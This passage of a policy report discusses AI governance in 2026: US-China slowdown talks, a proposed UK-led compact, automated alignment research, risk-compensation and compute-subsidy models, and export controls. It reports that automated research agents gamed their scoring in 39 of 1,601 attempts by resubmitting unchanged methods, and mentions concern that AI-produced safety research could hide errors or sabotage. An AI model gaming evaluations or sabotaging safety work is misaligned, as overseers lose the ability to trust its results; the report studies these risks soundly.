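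The two countries' public positions are much further apart than the hotline suggests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

AI workers and much of the American public are more cautious. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures by IFP's count, called for the means to slow automated AI research through international coordination. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. The poll doesn't show whether those people would still favour slowing down if China refused to.

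On 30 November, Britain's prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
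- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of these restricts how fast or how far AI may advance. The compact is closest to the testing level of Amodei's plan, so it is easier to sign but does not stop the race. Burnham aims for agreement at a summit in November 2027 but has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the meantime, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Although Britain's AI industry is small, its institute is comparatively well funded. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham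 warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the equivalent American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Agreement after a crisis

Chatham House doubts that any of this will produce strong rules soon. It argues that lasting governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing clearly hurts politicians more than coordinating does. The two leading powers put national advantage first, middle powers care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and regulators depend on the companies for information. Governments also disagree about basic facts, and they can't enforce an agreement if they can't agree on whether someone has broken it.

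The events of 2026 mostly fit this argument. The Hugging Face breach did little lasting damage. Companies paused some work afterward and governments agreed to talk, but no government accepted a binding limit. The test ban also fits, since it came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

A crisis might also make agreement harder. If each country blamed the other for an attack, both might speed up, and a severe enough loss of control over AI would leave nobody in a position to negotiate. Even a crisis that frightened both governments into cooperating would give them little time to work out how to check each other's compliance. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, to work out how to detect nuclear tests. When their leaders later wanted a treaty, they knew which tests they could ban without inspectors. AI negotiators don't yet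 have a similar list of limits they could check without inspectors, but governments could start working on one before they agree on any limit.

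## Making safety cheaper and using a lead

Inspections and treaties may take years, but in the meantime developers and governments can make it easier to be careful without a rival's consent. They can lower the safety tax, so that the same precautions take less time and money or reduce performance less. Or a leader can use part of its lead to work on safety.

### Sharing and funding safety research

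Suppose a precaution delays each new model by six weeks, and one company finds a way to do it in one week. If it publishes the method, careful rivals also save five weeks, so the company keeps its position relative to them. Careless rivals have less to gain by skipping the precaution. Amodei relies partly on this effect. He founded Anthropic expecting other companies to adopt the safety methods it published.

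A company will usually do less of this research than the field needs because most of the benefit goes to others. This is the standard argument for public funding. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2021 model by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can be excessive and hold back useful innovation.

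### Automated safety research

AI could also do some of the research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 powered the automated researchers. For each problem, they chose a small open-weight model to fix and ran the same procedure:

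1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and, once a monitor had approved the code, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
3. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. It rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.
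4. The agents compared scores and tried again.

The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers. A method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the safety tests.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been working towards. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

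Chen and colleagues then took seven of the problems and asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of them. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck.

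A smaller experiment is closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The study has several limits, most of which its authors state:

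- It covers only problems that existing tests can measure, and good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in use.
- Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of frontier training.
- The methods may have damaged abilities that the tests didn't cover.
- Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

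The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research is harder to check, an AI's results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the AI isn't sabotaging the work. Developers would then train the next model, wrongly believing they had made it safe. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this danger by choosing problems where tests decide what works. Their results are good evidence that AI can make routine safety work cheaper, but little evidence about the work that is hardest to judge.

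Automation could also speed up capability research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues expect this to be a problem when failures appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each experiment then takes much longer. If AI made safety research three times as fast and capability research five times as fast, each safety result would take less time, but safety research would fall further behind capability research.

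### Why cheaper safety may not reduce risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. With seatbelts, this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but in an AI race it can cancel all of the benefit, because each developer can use a safer method to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of this trade-off between safety and performance, built by Robert Trager and four co-authors.

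In a simplified example, two equal developers compete, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its AI's performance. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and each point of performance adds one percentage point to the risk. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses an amount equal to the prize's value. In equilibrium, each developer builds an AI with 20 points of performance and a 20% risk of disaster.

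Now suppose a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. Each developer responds by building an AI with 40 points, and the risk is still 20%. The result changes if there is a limit to the performance anyone can reach.

| Highest performance possible | Risk before the breakthrough | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20% | 20% |
| 30 points | 20% | 15% |
| 20 points | 20% | 10% |

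In this example, the equilibrium risk without a limit is 1/(3 + 2d), where d is each developer's loss from a disaster, as a multiple of the prize. The formula doesn't include the risk per point of performance, so making safety cheaper doesn't change the equilibrium risk. The risk does fall as d rises, to about 4% when d is 10, which is an argument for strict liability laws.

Risk compensation is therefore strongest when developers could still gain performance by accepting more danger. According to Modeling Cooperation, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation also make it more likely. A safety breakthrough can increase the total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. Once developers reach the limit of performance, further safety improvements reduce the risk, unless they also help developers raise that limit.

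This implies, oddly, that small safety improvements may help most when developers are reckless, since they already have little room to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that risk compensation can weaken or reverse the effect of safety work when competitors are holding back the riskiest technologies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work for safety reasons, so they probably aren't at the limit. If safety work went faster, Anthropic might end its current delay sooner and start training with the same risk as before. The public would benefit from getting better AI earlier but wouldn't be any safer. Faster safety research couldn't shorten a compulsory 60-day wait, so developers could get more safety work done in that time.

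Companies may also leave an effective safety method unused even when it is easy to adopt. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company under outside pressure has a reason to choose the measures that best satisfy its critics, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. Making methods easier to adopt helps more reliably when the people choosing them worry about the dangers those methods address.

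### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Performance, p, and safety, s, are:

p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much extra computing helps. A higher θ means that more powerful AI is harder to make safe.

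When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, θ has to be above 1. Suppose a price rise leads a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster to halve its computing for both purposes. If θ is 2, the chance rises to 93%, because the less powerful AI is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 88%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a less powerful AI.

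Subsidies for one developer have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the developer cares only about winning. A smaller subsidy can make things worse, even if the more careful company receives it, because a rival may neglect safety to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is much harder than its rival does. If their views differ only somewhat, subsidising the more careful one often reduces safety.

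These findings come from computer solutions at many test points, not from mathematical proofs. But they are a good reason for governments to fund safety research that every developer can use, rather than give a favoured company cheap chips. Jensen and colleagues also suggest studying discounts on computing for developers that commit to a certain level of safety.

### Spending three months of a six-month lead

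A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down and still finish first. Suppose it leads by six months and stops capability work for three months to concentrate on safety. It will keep half its lead if its rival continues at its usual pace, but may lose all of it if the rival speeds up.

| Rival's pace | Lead left after the pause, in months of normal progress | When the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
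| Unchanged | 3 | Never, if both then go at the same pace |
| 50% faster | 1.5 | 3 months after the leader resumes |
| Twice as fast | 0 | As the leader resumes |

A rival that stayed 50% faster would catch up in a year without the pause and in six months with it. To keep three months of its lead over such a rival, the leader could pause for only two months. The leader also needs a good estimate of its lead. If it were only four months ahead, a three-month pause would leave it half a month behind the faster rival.

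A rival might speed up because it sees a chance to win, or because AI is making its research faster. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But a rival that depends on copying the leader could slow down, since there would be fewer new models to copy.

The American industry as a whole has a half-year lead over China, but hardly any single company has six months to use, because its American rivals are much closer than that. The United States would therefore probably need a law to make its developers use the lead together.

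Developers can also try to increase their lead before using it. A larger lead lets a developer be more careful, but Redwood Research warns that the effect is weaker than it seems, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

### Export controls and stolen weights

In this strategy, export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers so that American ones have more time to be careful. A developer's supply of advanced chips limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the disadvantage of having fewer chips compounds, because developers also need computing power to find more efficient methods. It cites an analysis that found the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

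Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With an 18-month lead, the leader could pause for three months while a rival moved twice as fast and still be 12 months ahead. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If China's computing power doubled every six months, it would reach the current American level in about 21 months. However, Chinese companies could narrow the gap in capability sooner by concentrating their chips on a few projects or copying American methods. Anthropic benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

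Chip controls don't prevent a rival from renting computing power abroad or stealing a finished model. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. He also wants stricter measures against distillation and better protection for model weights and confidential training methods.

Theft is the quickest way for a leader to lose its advantage. A rival that stole the leader's newest weights would have an equally capable model almost at once, leaving the leader no extra time for safety work. Anthropic is replacing outside software components with its own to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This takes time now but makes it more likely that Anthropic will still have a lead to use for safety later.

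### Does a wider lead make China less willing to cooperate?

Export controls may make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the American controls of October 2022 "sweeping, unilateral" and says the race between the two countries has no winners. Tighter controls could convince China that any slowdown is meant to keep it permanently behind, and Salib expects China to reject that kind of deal.

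A wider lead could also make the race more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a highly hostile rival that is behind but still has a chance of winning cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that a rival very far behind has less reason to take that risk and may give up altogether. Controls that increased the American lead from six months to 12 might therefore raise the risk, even if a much larger lead would lower it. Nobody knows how large the lead would have to be before the risk started to fall, and China is unlikely to give up a technology it considers vital to its economy and army.

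Anthropic replies that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that his support for export controls and his worries about racing "aren't really opposed". He worried about the United States and China being equally matched. With a large lead, the United States could wait for a good agreement and offer to relax some controls in return for verifiable restraint.

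That bargaining power is useful only if the United States is willing to give up some of its advantage. In the 1972 arms talks, it was unwilling to give up its advantage in multiple-warhead missiles. Anthropic also wants an American lead for military reasons and so that democracies can set the rules for AI. A government that shares those aims may be reluctant to use half its lead for safety.

The controls haven't prevented talks, since China agreed to the September dialogue while they were in force. But there is no evidence yet that the American lead has won any concession on the pace of development. China would have more reason to believe the controls serve safety if the United States said in advance how much of the extra time it would use to slow its own developers.
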